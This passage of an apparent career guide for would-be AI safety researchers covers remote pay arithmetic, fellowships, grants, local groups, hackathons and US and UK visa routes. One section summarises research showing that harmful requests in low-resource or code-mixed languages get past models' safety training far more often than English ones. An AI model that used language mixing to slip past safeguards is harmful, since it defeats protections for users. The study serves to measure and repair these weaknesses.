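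A contractor who accepts an employee's rate takes a pay cut. Suppose an employee earns £81,000 a year and has 25 days of holiday plus eight public holidays. They work 227 of the year's roughly 260 weekdays. A contractor who takes the same days off needs £81,000 ÷ 227 = £357 a day to earn the same salary, compared with the £312 they would get by dividing it by 260. They also have to pay for their own pension, health insurance and accountant.

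Contractor status also carries a legal risk. If the organisation sets the hours, directs the daily work and is the contractor's only client, authorities in many countries may decide the contractor is really an employee. They can then demand unpaid contributions, usually from the organisation but sometimes from both sides.

An employer of record hires the researcher on a local employment contract, pays the salary and deducts tax. The foreign organisation directs the work and pays the employer of record the full cost of employment plus a fee, often several hundred dollars a month. The researcher gets most of the protections of a local job, and an ordinary payslip to show a landlord or bank. Before accepting, they should ask whether the advertised salary also has to cover the employer's costs. If an £81,000 budget must cover a £6,000 yearly fee and employer contributions of 20% of salary, the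 salary is (£81,000 − £6,000) ÷ 1.2 = £62,500.

Under either arrangement, the contract should specify the currency, the notice period, who owns the code, and whether the researcher may publish. The right to publish matters most to someone who is still building a record.

### Paid fellowships and research grants

Paid remote fellowships are an option between a volunteer project and a job. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, is for people outside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows can work remotely or from an office in Berkeley and receive a monthly stipend and computing resources. This fellowship suits people who cannot move better than the MATS fellowship, which pays $6,400 a month plus housing but requires travel.

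The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society, offered three remote, policy-oriented fellowships on similar dates. *CHT's Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship* lists the terms as $30,000 for six months at 15 hours a week, ten of which must overlap with US Eastern time. That comes to about $75 an hour, but the centre pays when fellows complete each of three milestones, so they need savings to last until the first payment.

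Grants let people choose their own topic. BlueDot offers Rapid Grants for small projects, including computing, and Career Transition Grants for people moving into the field. Coefficient Giving also funds career transitions. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on catastrophic risks, has in the past supported individuals in many countries, often with tens of thousands of dollars for three to twelve months. On Manifund, applicants publish their proposals and donors decide whether to support them. BASE needed $50,000 for its plan and raised $11,000 there in a year, $10,000 of it from one donor. Public appeals are an unreliable source of funding for newcomers without a well-known supporter.

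Funders change their rules often, so an applicant should confirm that the money can go to an individual in their country and that a local bank will accept it. In many countries a living stipend counts as income, and a foreign funder normally deducts no tax, so the researcher must pay it later. Money for computing may be exempt if the researcher keeps it separate and has receipts. The budget can reasonably include a local accountant's fee.

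The following budget covers six months in a city where a researcher needs $1,800 a month to live. It assumes that tax and contributions take 25% of the money for living costs.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Living costs for six months | $10,800 |
| Tax and contributions on that amount | $3,600 |
| Computing | $1,500 |
| Desk in a shared office | $600 |
| Two further months of living costs, with tax | $4,800 |
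| **Total** | **$21,300** |

The two extra months matter because there is usually a gap between grants. To avoid one when a decision takes three months, a researcher on a six-month grant has to apply for the next grant halfway through, when there may be few results to show. A funder may refuse to pay for a gap, and the researcher then has to save for it. Someone who gets $1,800 a month for six months and then waits three months without income has averaged $1,200 a month.

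Money problems drive out people who might have done well. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes spending six months volunteering for two AI safety organisations and taking courses, while treating her paid web design work as a side project. She had promising leads but no contract. She was not looking for research work, but commenters with other backgrounds recognised the pattern. One commenter's mentor was leaving the field because her family needed the income. The commenter suspected that the long wait favours people who can afford it over those who would contribute most.

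Independent researchers also work without colleagues. A reply to *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, an essay on remote work in alignment, calls funding for independent research "a pretty hard path" because most people find it much harder to work alone than in a team. It makes sense to arrange Gleave's minimum of mentoring, an hour every other week, before applying. A joint grant for two people is another solution, as is a part-time post in an adjacent group, which also covers some of the rent. For most beginners, a mentored project is a safer first step than an independent grant.

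### Is remote talent going unused?

By March 2023, *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* had argued that alignment organisations lose good researchers by insisting on relocation. According to the essay, people whose family ties or lack of savings make moving too risky are also less likely to have a famous university or employer on their CV, and have less spare time for unpaid alignment research. Funders look for these credentials and unpaid work as signs of ability, so they overlook such people and conclude that there is little remote talent.

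The shortage of jobs reinforces itself. A programmer who sees no remote alignment jobs has little reason to spend evenings on alignment, and so never produces work that would show their talent. If more organisations hired remotely, more people would try. Some might later move for a secure senior job, but not for the junior one they need first. Opening offices in more cities would help less, according to the essay, because the field is too small to support many offices and a career that depends on the only employer in town is fragile.

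Employers have reasons to refuse remote work. A remote employee in another country makes joint planning harder and brings payroll costs, legal risk and awkward meeting times. Companies also may not want their unreleased models on a computer they do not control. The essay concedes that remote work may be less efficient, but argues that the best remote candidates could be good enough to make up for this.

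Whether hiring from a larger remote pool makes up for the loss in output depends on how much researchers' productivity varies. Suppose an employer has 100 local candidates and would have 1,000 if it accepted remote ones. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution, the best of the 1,000 is typically about 0.73 standard deviations above the best of the 100. If each standard deviation multiplies output by 1.3, the best of the 1,000 is 1.3^0.73 ≈ 1.2 times as productive, which is too little to make up for the 30–40% loss that the LessWrong team member guessed at. If each standard deviation doubles output, the best of the 1,000 is about 1.66 times as productive, which is enough to make up for a 30% loss and almost enough for 40%.

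The weakest part of the case for remote hiring is the calculation's assumption that employers can pick out the best of 1,000 applicants. To address this, the essay proposes judging people by samples of their work and offering training that they can combine with a full-time job.

Training of this kind has since grown a lot. The 6,000 applications to SPAR show that many people want to do safety research part-time from home, although some applicants live in hubs and not all of them are necessarily talented. It is unclear whether paid remote jobs have kept pace. Supervision may now be scarcer than talent, since every new researcher needs feedback from someone experienced, wherever they live. Kairos argued in April 2026 that generalists who can run projects had replaced researchers as the field's largest shortage. If so, hiring more junior researchers remotely would help little until more people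 can manage them.

The essay's author admits to wanting remote jobs and not knowing how many able people would take them. Employers could find out fairly cheaply by dividing work into short paid assignments, which a commenter on Marais's post suggested so that both sides could judge the fit before committing for longer. In research, an assignment might be a six-week contract to reproduce a result or test a monitor, open to people in any country. If the best remote contractors did as well as recent office hires, the employer would have a reason to offer them permanent jobs.

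## Local groups, institutes and research topics

Remote programmes provide courses and mentors, but participants still spend most of the week working alone. Anyone who wants colleagues in a city with no AI safety employer has to start a group or find an institution that works on related questions. A group takes little to start but is hard to keep going, because it usually relies on volunteers' spare time. Several institutions in Africa, Latin America and Asia pay researchers, though mostly for policy work and studies of how AI systems behave in local languages and services.

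### Reading groups and shared offices

A reading group needs only a room and about five people who keep coming. BAISH, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, holds one every other Thursday. A member presents a whole paper for 30–40 minutes, and the group discusses it for about as long. BAISH puts the recording on YouTube, so the speaker has something public to show a future mentor. BAISH also runs a 13-week course and a workshop where participants reproduce recent safety papers in code. The workshop is probably the most useful part for a future researcher, because participants practice running experiments instead of only discussing them.

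BAISH's website also lists a six-month research stipend of $600 a month, plus computing, for 20 hours of work a week. That is about $7 an hour, which may suit a student who lives with their parents but not someone with children. A sister organisation, FAIR, does alignment and evaluation research at the University of Buenos Aires.

In Nigeria, AI Safety Hub NG plans to start groups at four to six universities in its first year, each led by a trained student. Student leaders graduate, so a group lasts longer if it always has a second leader who will graduate after the first.

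A shared office helps people who already have remote work. The Singapore AI Safety Hub has desks and an events space, and 112 people came to its launch party. Members from Truthful AI, FAR.AI and Apart Research presented their work there, so someone employed by one of them can work beside people from the others. The hub has since added a three-month residential fellowship. According to *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open*, fellows receive S$5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 per project for computing.

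A web forum post proposes similar offices in cities such as Seattle, Denver and Montreal, which have many technology workers but no AI safety office. The post says they would probably help mid-career people most, but it also lists difficulties. Few people will join a field with no local presence, and without people to use an office, few funders will pay for one. The people able to run an office well could do other valuable work, and it might keep some researchers away from a hub where they would have learned more.

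A group can test demand for an office before signing a lease by renting desks in a shared office one day a week. At $15 a desk per day, six people would spend about $390 a month in total. If only two still come after three months, demand is too low to justify a lease.

### One hackathon, two organisers

At a research hackathon, teams turn an idea into a short report in a weekend. Apart Research ran its Global South AI Safety Hackathon in June 2026 at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and Apart judged all 216 submissions together. Organisers in Mexico ran two of the sites, in Mérida and Guadalajara. A political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised the Bogotá site in six weeks.

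| | Mexico | Bogotá |
|---|---|---|
| Registered or applied | 106 | 179 |
| Attended | 65, including 3 online | 33 on the first day |
| Cost per person | About $35 | About $104 |
| Reports submitted | 19 | 11 |
| Reports in the top 20% of all sites | 1 | 6 |

The Mexican figures come from *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026). Universities and a state innovation centre lent the venues, which kept the cost low. Before choosing topics, the organisers mapped existing related work in Mexico and found mostly AI security and governance. Anyone starting a group could do the same and use the map to find possible speakers and supervisors. A three-hour rehearsal on the first day showed that many participants expected to build a product, so the mentors had time to steer them towards a research question.

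No participant in Mexico had previous AI safety research experience, and the Mexican teams did worse than average, as one might expect of beginners. One of their 19 reports reached the top 20% and four reached the top half. Of 19 average reports, about four would reach the top 20% and nine or ten the top half. AI Safety México considers its teams' results notable and concludes that experience mattered less than expected, but the results don't support that conclusion.

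Six of Bogotá's 11 reports reached the top 20%, compared with about two for an average group of that size. Two reports won $1,000 each. The organiser had accepted about 60 of the 179 applicants, after asking each which problem they would work on and how they would start. This selection probably explains much of the result, though the speakers also stayed as mentors. The organiser thought the well-known judges and speakers did most to attract strong applicants. Advertising on LinkedIn cost $180 and brought one application.

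After the weekend, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey at the Bogotá site said they were actively trying to move into AI safety, and one more already worked in it. But 33 people came on the first day, so the share of attendees trying to move into the field could be as low as 42%. The organiser had favoured applicants who already knew the subject, so some were probably trying before they arrived. "Trying" can mean anything from reading a course page to applying for jobs, and people who have just finished a report at five in the morning are likely to be enthusiastic. The answers show that participants enjoyed the event and wanted to continue, but not how many will become researchers.

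Nine of the 16 said they were already continuing their project or starting related work, which is a better sign because others can check it. The organisers had little follow-up to report when they wrote their accounts. Seven weeks after the event, AI Safety México reported that Apart had accepted one of the 19 projects into its fellowship. That project proposes AI regulation to protect a middle power's sovereignty. Apart had not yet made its selection from the Bogotá event. The organiser there had held a reunion and individual meetings, and one speaker was discussing a research group on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to misbehave.

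Organisers could learn far more by writing to every participant a year later to ask for their current job and links to whatever they have published. With 33 or 65 people, this takes a day or two. People who don't reply should count as having left, unless a search finds them.

### Who pays researchers locally

The ILINA Program trains African researchers in AI safety. Its coordinator is a doctoral student at Cambridge who studied law in Nairobi, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The listing *Junior Research Fellowship* describes weekly seminars from April to June 2026 and a research project from August to November, at least 20 hours a week. Fellows work remotely, meet occasionally, and receive $5,000. Technical fellows need to know Python, and governance fellows need a background in the social sciences or humanities.

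ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* gives examples of the governance work. A fellow might advise African governments on AI policy, study what a country should change if it copies the European Union's AI Act, or examine how whistleblower protection laws apply when experts disagree about whether a danger is real. Fellows can also test whether AI models help people with manipulation or surveillance. The previous year's list, *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, focused more explicitly on catastrophic and existential risks.

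The University of Cape Town has a more permanent centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which it launched with the Global Center on AI Governance in September 2025. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* names a Canadian development agency and the British foreign ministry as its funders. The hub offers doctoral and research assistant positions and plans two courses for fourth-year students, one in mathematics. UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists fieldwork on gender-based violence involving AI, tools to detect disinformation in African languages, and methods for attacking African-trained models to find their weaknesses. The researchers do mostly applied and policy work, so someone who wants to study deceptive models would need to ask whether a supervisor there could guide that.

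Cape Town also hosted the Cooperative AI fellowship, in which Kundu and Abead took part. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that it accepted about one in 100 applicants and that the ten fellows came from countries including Sudan, Brazil and Switzerland, so living in Cape Town does not guarantee a place. Before the programme began, AI Safety South Africa estimated the cost at about $20,500 per fellow in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. This included a three-month stipend of about $9,400, or 46% of the total.

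Some shorter posts are open to people who have a doctorate or are working on one. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship for four researchers from universities in Southern Africa, who help develop the institute's framework for studying AI governance.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi in February 2026, is an alliance, so its members do the hiring. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) names five founding partners, including Digital Futures Lab in India, the institute ITS Rio in Brazil, and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Their first projects are:

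- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- advice for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, applied to effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) describes the work people do at such an organisation. Its research associates and managers study how courts use AI, how schools teach it, and how to account for gender when evaluating it. The network has announced a Global South AI Safety Report, with the first edition due before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras institute warned that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. A member organisation with its own budget is therefore a better place to apply, since a network can announce many projects before anyone has money to staff them.

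Government institutes can be among the best local employers. They test models, write policy and work with foreign governments, and they need staff based in the country. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) lists institutes, some now called security institutes, in the United States, the UK, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, and reports finding none in Africa. A researcher in Seoul or Toronto may be able to work for a government institute without leaving the country, but should check the rules on citizenship and security clearance early.

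Singapore's institute is part of Nanyang Technological University. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, it is based on the university's Digital Trust Centre, which has a $50 million grant for research on trust technologies, including AI safety. The institute does technical work and develops policy with the government's media and communications authority. For a doctoral student at the university, it could be both an adjacent group and a government employer.

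### Topics that need someone on the spot

Some safety questions are easier to answer for somebody who lives where people use the system.

Language is the clearest example. A researcher in Lusaka may be able to tell whether a chatbot's answer in Bemba is dangerous, which few people at the company that built it can do. At the launch in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation pointed out that a woman whose waters have broken may use a phrase that translates as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes this literally misses an emergency. Digital Watch also reports that Masakhane, an African language project, works on 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 documented languages. One Mexican hackathon team studied dialect, testing whether regional slang gets past a model's safety training.

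Other research depends on access to people and places. AI Safety Zambia, a group founded in 2026, tests leading AI models and collects Zambians' reports of scams and deepfakes. One of the winning teams in Bogotá assembled a dataset of attacks by illegal armed groups using modified commercial drones. A foreign researcher could have done either project, but would have needed local contacts and much more time. To study AI in a hospital or court, a researcher also needs the institution's permission. This may take months, so it is wise to ask before planning the rest of the project.

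Working on national policy requires knowing how a country's ministries and courts operate. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) recommends that the Africa AI Council set up a temporary working group on the subject. Policy researchers have plenty to do, but a government that has done nothing about AI safety may also have no budget for advice.

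### A multilingual safety study

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise several of their own experiments, which they designed to need little computing. Banerjee and Mukherjee work at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, far from any AI safety hub. The main experiment tests whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages, and whether a small change to the model can fix any difference.

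The team built a test, XThreatBench, from real attempts to make models misbehave. It contains 3,150 translated prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have much less training text. When the researchers gave the prompts to open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, the models produced unsafe answers far more often in the languages with little training text.

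The repair adjusts attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. For each language, Banerjee and colleagues adjusted only the heads that contributed most to harmful answers, about 3% of the model's parameters. The models became safer in all ten languages and kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and truthfulness. Their summary gives no rates for individual languages, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Translated prompts also reflect the threats English speakers thought of and may miss local ones.

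A related experiment tested harmful requests reworded to mix languages within a sentence, as many people do with Hindi and English, for example. These requests succeeded about 69% of the time, compared with about 9% in plain English. The model's attention moved away from words such as "violence" towards harmless parts of the sentence. A correction that restored attention to the dangerous words recovered about 80% of the lost safety. If this means 80% of the 60-point gap, mixed-language requests would still succeed about 21% of the time, more than twice as often as those in plain English.

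A native speaker could improve on this kind of study by writing new prompts instead of translating old ones. Two design points matter. The first is sample size. Suppose a model complies with 9% of 300 harmful requests in English and 14% of 300 in Yucatec Maya. Treated as separate samples, the gap of 5 percentage points has a standard error of

√(0.09 × 0.91/300 + 0.14 × 0.86/300) ≈ 2.6 points,

so it is about 1.9 standard errors and falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 1,000 requests in each language, the same gap would be 3.5 standard errors. Comparing the same request in both languages usually gives a more sensitive test.

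An AI grader may be as weak in Maya as the model it is grading, so at least two Maya speakers should grade a sample of answers independently. The percentage of answers they agree on can overstate their reliability. If each marks 10% of the answers as harmful, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, which is only moderate, and they should discuss their disagreements and rewrite the instructions before grading the rest.

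### Alignment jobs or a separate career?

Multilingual safety research can lead to alignment work, as it did for Yong, but nobody seems to have counted how often it does. An organiser in Nigeria says that when people hear about his safety work there, they usually pause politely, as if wondering whether it is really AI safety. He replies that alignment depends on whose values a model learns, and that a model trained mostly on Western text is often wrong about mental distress or good manners in West Africa. He has a point, but an alignment team with one vacancy will still want to know how an applicant can help with the models it works on.

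Some research questions about local languages are more relevant to alignment than others. The experiment with mixed languages is adversarial robustness research, and its result suggests that safety training can fail on any input that differs enough from the training data. An alignment team has reason to care about that even if it has no Hindi-speaking users. A dataset of polite and impolite answers in Hindi is useful mainly to people building services for India. A researcher who wants to move into alignment later can use a local language to test a general claim about models, and repeat the experiment in another language to see whether the claim holds.

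The separate career is respectable and may offer more local jobs. GSMA advertised for an *AI Research Lead* in London or Nairobi to guide the design of language models for widely spoken African languages, on a contract until 24 December 2026. This could be excellent work for African users, but its main purpose is to build better models. The jobs at Digital Futures Lab are closer to safety in the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad sense, and much further from the catastrophic risks that guide the 80,000 Hours job board.

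### Early warnings from Brazil

In June 2023, a Brazilian who had worked on Condor Camp, a project for university students interested in catastrophic risks, published a post with three warnings about building AI safety groups in low- and middle-income countries. He called it a rough draft and was less sure of his advice than of his account of recent events.

His first fear was that weak early efforts could discredit the subject. Professors in Brazil, India and Mexico had told students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Officials who met an unprepared group might turn to one of the many other groups with opinions on AI and never come back. He therefore advised organisers to start by teaching a few colleagues, ask experienced people for comments early, and approach politicians only once they have a track record.

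Later experience is more encouraging. Since the hackathon, three research centres and the state government of Jalisco have engaged with the work of AI Safety México, and the Cape Town hub receives government funding from two countries. However, these reports come from the organisers and funders, so they are unlikely to include professors who were unimpressed by an event. In Bogotá, a volunteer opened the weekend with an AI-generated talk on governance that the organiser had not checked. The talk went badly, and the organiser suspects that it reduced attendance for the remaining sessions. Teaching a small group of friends first remains good advice, because a bad session there does no lasting damage.

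His second warning was about money. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large source of grants, collapsed in November 2022, many projects in poorer countries slowed or stopped. Organisers there more often help support their families, so some had already taken other work by the time new funding arrived.

Later evidence strongly supports him. The organiser in Bogotá worked unpaid in the evenings around a full-time job, and concluded that organisers' time limited the project more than talent or the cost of the event. BAISH is run by 16 volunteers with limited hours, according to Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*. ILINA wanted to increase its stipends to $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, but still needed $79,950, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. AI Safety South Africa has done better, with $117,000 from Open Philanthropy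 and $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anyone starting a group should assume it will have no income for the first year, and choose activities that can be neglected for a month without collapsing.

The third warning was that some recruits end up in capabilities research. The Condor Camp organiser had met people who became convinced that AI safety mattered, left a poorer country for a fellowship, and then took capabilities jobs at AI companies. He had only anecdotes, and acknowledged that safety and capabilities work are often hard to tell apart. A commenter thought organisers should worry less about accidentally advancing capabilities, since AI was already progressing without them.

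Nobody can yet say how common this is, because organisers tend to count only the people who stay. AI Safety South Africa's founder reports having helped at least ten people decide to move into AI safety, including a MATS fellow and a software engineer at BlueDot. The organisation had also run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Manifund's page doesn't cover what the others did. Organisers should therefore ask about capabilities work when they follow up a year after a course or hackathon, and publish the number of people doing it alongside the successes.

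## Moving later, moving briefly or staying

Someone who starts at home can still move later, or spend a few months in a hub and come back. Both require a government's permission, and most visas that allow research work also require an employer or host in the country. Applying for a hub job is usually worthwhile if the application takes a few evenings, but spending years just to become eligible for a visa seldom is.

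### Work visas for the United States

The H-1B is the usual US visa for skilled professionals. An employer petitions for a named person, who can then work for that employer for three years at first and normally six at most. Companies share about 85,000 new visas a year, allocated by lottery if there are too many candidates. Under a December 2025 rule, candidates at the highest of four wage levels get four entries in the lottery and those at the lowest get one, which puts junior researchers at a disadvantage. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that registrations have since fallen by nearly 40%, which improves the average candidate's odds.

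The cost is harder to predict. Davies and Mochernak (2026), in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty*, put the filing fee before September 2025 at $2,000–5,000. In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 payment, mainly for new workers who were still abroad, and he later extended it to September 2027. Courts in Massachusetts and California have blocked it, and employers did not have to pay it as of the end of November 2026, but the government has appealed. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) warns that the authorities intend to collect the money if they win. A nonprofit that hires somebody from Manila on a $105,000 salary could therefore end up paying almost twice what it planned for the first year. In October, immigration officials began approving petitions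 filed without the payment, but a law firm quoted in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026) said that some could remain stuck.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a second charge that would affect more people. It would add $103,265 to every petition that counts towards the yearly cap, including petitions for foreign students already in the country. The proposal was not in force in October. Universities, their affiliated nonprofits and nonprofit research organisations are outside the cap, so they skip the lottery and would not owe this fee. For a beginner abroad, a university laboratory or a qualifying research nonprofit is therefore a more realistic sponsor than an AI company, unless the government wins its appeals over the $100,000 payment, which has no general exemption for universities.

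Junior H-1B staff may also become more expensive to employ. The law sets a minimum wage for H-1B workers by occupation, area and level of experience. A March 2026 proposal would raise the entry-level minimum from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local wages in the occupation. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026) reports that the final version reached the last stage of review in November and may differ from the proposal.

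The O-1 visa is for people of extraordinary ability and has no yearly cap or lottery. Scientists usually have to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as major awards, original contributions, scholarly articles and judging other people's work, and officials then decide whether the whole record puts the person near the top of their field. The University of Southern California tells its departments to start six months ahead and says the first visa lasts up to three years. A beginner with one workshop paper has little chance, but someone who has spent five years in a research group in a related field, published at the main conferences and reviewed for them may have a good case, even if none of their papers are about alignment.

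Only a US employer or agent can file an O-1 petition, according to the regulation reproduced in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(o)*. People cannot file for themselves, and a foreign employer has to go through a US agent. An agent can file for someone who will work with several organisations, but still has to show what work the person is coming to do.

Permanent residence (a "green card") usually requires an employer to sponsor the applicant too, but people with an outstanding record, or whose work officials consider to be in the national interest, can apply for themselves. Applicants born in India or China may then wait years for a place in the annual quota.

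### Work visas for the UK

The Skilled Worker visa ties a person to an employer with a sponsor licence. The job must be in an eligible occupation and pay enough. The general minimum salary rose to £41,700 in July 2025, with lower limits for some new graduates and people with doctorates. Most research salaries at London's AI safety organisations exceed this, so the harder part is getting an offer from a licensed employer. Applicants can check the government's public register of licensed sponsors before spending a weekend on a work test.

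Global Talent is the better visa for an established researcher. It needs no job offer, lasts up to five years at a time, and lets its holder change employers or work independently. Most applicants first need an endorsement, which a researcher can get through a senior university appointment, certain fellowships, a grant from an approved funder held at an approved institution, or a review by one of the national academies. The academy review suits people whose main asset is their publications, but they normally need a doctorate or equivalent experience and a letter from an eminent expert in Britain. Someone with a grant from a philanthropic AI safety fund should check that both the funder and the host institution are on the official lists before relying on the grant for an endorsement.

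Two other UK visas don't require a sponsoring employer. Recent graduates of certain leading foreign universities can get a High Potential Individual visa for two years, or three with a doctorate. The Youth Mobility Scheme lets young citizens of some countries, including Canada and Taiwan, live and work in the UK for about two years, though Taiwanese applicants have to enter a ballot. Neither visa leads directly to permanent residence, so a holder who wants to stay needs to find a sponsor or qualify for Global Talent before it runs out.

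### Why a research grant seldom gets an independent researcher a visa

| Visa | Who has to support the application | Length | Difficulty for an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | US employer | 3 years, usually extendable to 6 | A grant is not a job |
| O-1 | US employer or agent | Up to 3 years at first | High standard and a planned programme of work |
| J-1 research scholar | Approved exchange sponsor | 3 weeks to 5 years | Needs a host and proof of money |
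| UK Skilled Worker | Licensed UK employer | Up to 5 years at a time | A grant is not a job |
| UK Global Talent | Usually an endorsing body | Up to 5 years at a time | Needs a recognised record |

A Canadian who did independent alignment research needed a job to use the special United States work visas open to Canadians. He could have gone to London for two years without a job, but feared having to leave just as he had settled in. The one suggestion he received was to ask a university for help, but he did not know whether it would sign the papers for somebody with his own funding. He was happy to stay in Canada, perhaps in a city with a few other researchers, and work with collaborators online.

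The suggestion was good because the J-1 exchange visa can fit such a case. The researcher needs a host, a clear research purpose and enough money, which can come from a grant. The host does not have to be an approved sponsor. IREX's *U.S. Research Scholar Visa Sponsorship* describes how this nonprofit sponsors researchers at other US organisations for up to five years. A small safety nonprofit that has never hosted a foreign researcher could ask IREX whether it qualifies.

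Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or permanent residence. This rule can apply if a government paid for the visit, or if the visitor's home country has listed their skills as scarce. The Fulbright scholars in Kahn and MacGarvie's study had to go home because of it. Before accepting government money, anyone who hopes to move permanently should find out whether the rule would apply to them.

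A student finishing a master's degree in theoretical computer science in the UK faced a similar problem. The student wanted one or two years to do independent research and prepare for a doctorate in machine learning, but no employer would sponsor that, and several more years as a software engineer seemed a waste. The UK's Graduate visa lets new graduates stay without a sponsor, but a person can use it only once, and the student might need it more after the doctorate. The student leaned towards using it straight away, then finding an employer before the end of the doctorate. That order makes sense for anyone who expects a doctorate to make them easier to employ.

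### An engineer who considered medical school

A Taiwanese engineer proposed a much longer detour. He believed that American demand for computer scientists was falling fast and that doctors had a better chance of immigrating, so he was considering going to medical school, working as a resident doctor in a US hospital and eventually gaining permanent residence before turning to AI risk. He guessed that this would add five years, and that living in the United States might multiply his impact by three or even ten.

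One person who replied was firmly against it, mainly because few people could stay motivated through a medical degree they wanted only for the visa. This person advised him to treat location as one factor when comparing careers. If two paths seemed about equally good and one suited his location much better, he should explore that one first.

The replies also questioned the gain from moving. At a small safety organisation with many applicants, he would probably replace someone almost as good who already had the right to work. At an AI company, he might replace someone who had never thought about safety, but applying would barely change the chance of a safety-minded person getting the job. If the company chose at random, going from 10 safety-minded candidates per 1,000 others to 11 would raise that chance from about 1.0% to 1.1%. The engineer objected that some jobs lack people who can do them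 *well*, and the person replying agreed. Moving is worth more if he is much better than the runner-up, but he can only find that out by doing research, which medical school would delay.

The test used earlier for a doctorate also applies to his numbers. Suppose research will matter for ten years, and starting now gives 10 units of work. A five-year detour that triples his impact gives 3 × 5 = 15, so it is better only if it has more than a 67% chance of leading to a research job in the United States. If it multiplies his impact by ten, a 20% chance is enough. If it only makes up for the 30–40% loss that the LessWrong team member attributed to remote work, the multiplier is at most 1.7 and the detour gives at most 8.5, which is worse than starting now even if success is certain.

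Five years is also very optimistic. If medical school alone takes that long, he would then need at least three years of hospital training. Many foreign doctors do this training on a J-1 visa and afterwards have to go home for two years or get a waiver, typically by working for three years where doctors are scarce. That brings the total to ten or eleven years, and by then none of the ten would be left.

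The most useful reply suggested building unusual skills outside the field and applying once those skills had become scarce. In Taiwan, that could mean a doctorate or job in computer security or chip design. Either would pay him while he built those skills and could later support an O-1 visa application.

A researcher in Southeast Asia considered a shorter detour of two or three years. His passport was weak, so his surest way to Berkeley was a master's degree leading to residence in Canada, from which he could travel to the US more easily. He decided to spend the time on alignment instead, although he thought that failing to solve his location problem within five years would cut his potential impact by at least half. If being near a hub doubles a person's impact, a three-year detour is worthwhile when 2(*T* − 3) is greater than *T*, where *T* is the number of years that matter, so *T* has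 to be more than six. He found the arguments for short timelines convincing, so his decision was consistent with his beliefs.

### A few months in a hub

A short stay offers some of a hub's benefits without requiring a family to move. It can also show whether somebody likes the place and the work before they give up a lease or a job. These are the main kinds:

| Stay | Usual length | Who pays | Permission |
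|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | About 3 months, with possible extensions | MATS: $6,400 a month plus housing | Depends on nationality and site |
| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | 3 months | The programme: S$5,000 a month, housing and travel | A Singapore pass for most foreigners |
| Doctoral visit to a US university | Up to 6 months | Home university, grant or host | Often a J-1 |
| Doctoral visit to a UK university | Up to 6 months | Home university or grant | Often a visitor visa |
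| Conference | About a week | Employer, supervisor or travel grant | Visitor visa or visa waiver |

A fellowship provides the most research time. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours, compared with 260 for someone who spends 20 hours a week on SPAR for three months. Fellows also see their mentors informally and meet the other mentors. The MATS stipend totals nearly $18,000, so people without savings can take part, though someone paying a mortgage at home may still lose money. People with jobs have to ask for unpaid leave, and parents may need three months of childcare.

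Before accepting, fellows should ask which visa the programme supports, who files the papers and what happens if the visa arrives late. A visitor visa that covers meetings and a conference may not allow a paid fellowship. Organisations outside universities can sometimes host people under the J-1 trainee and intern categories. The U.S. Forest Service's *Program Categories & Time Limitations* gives maximum stays of 18 months for trainees and 12 months for interns.

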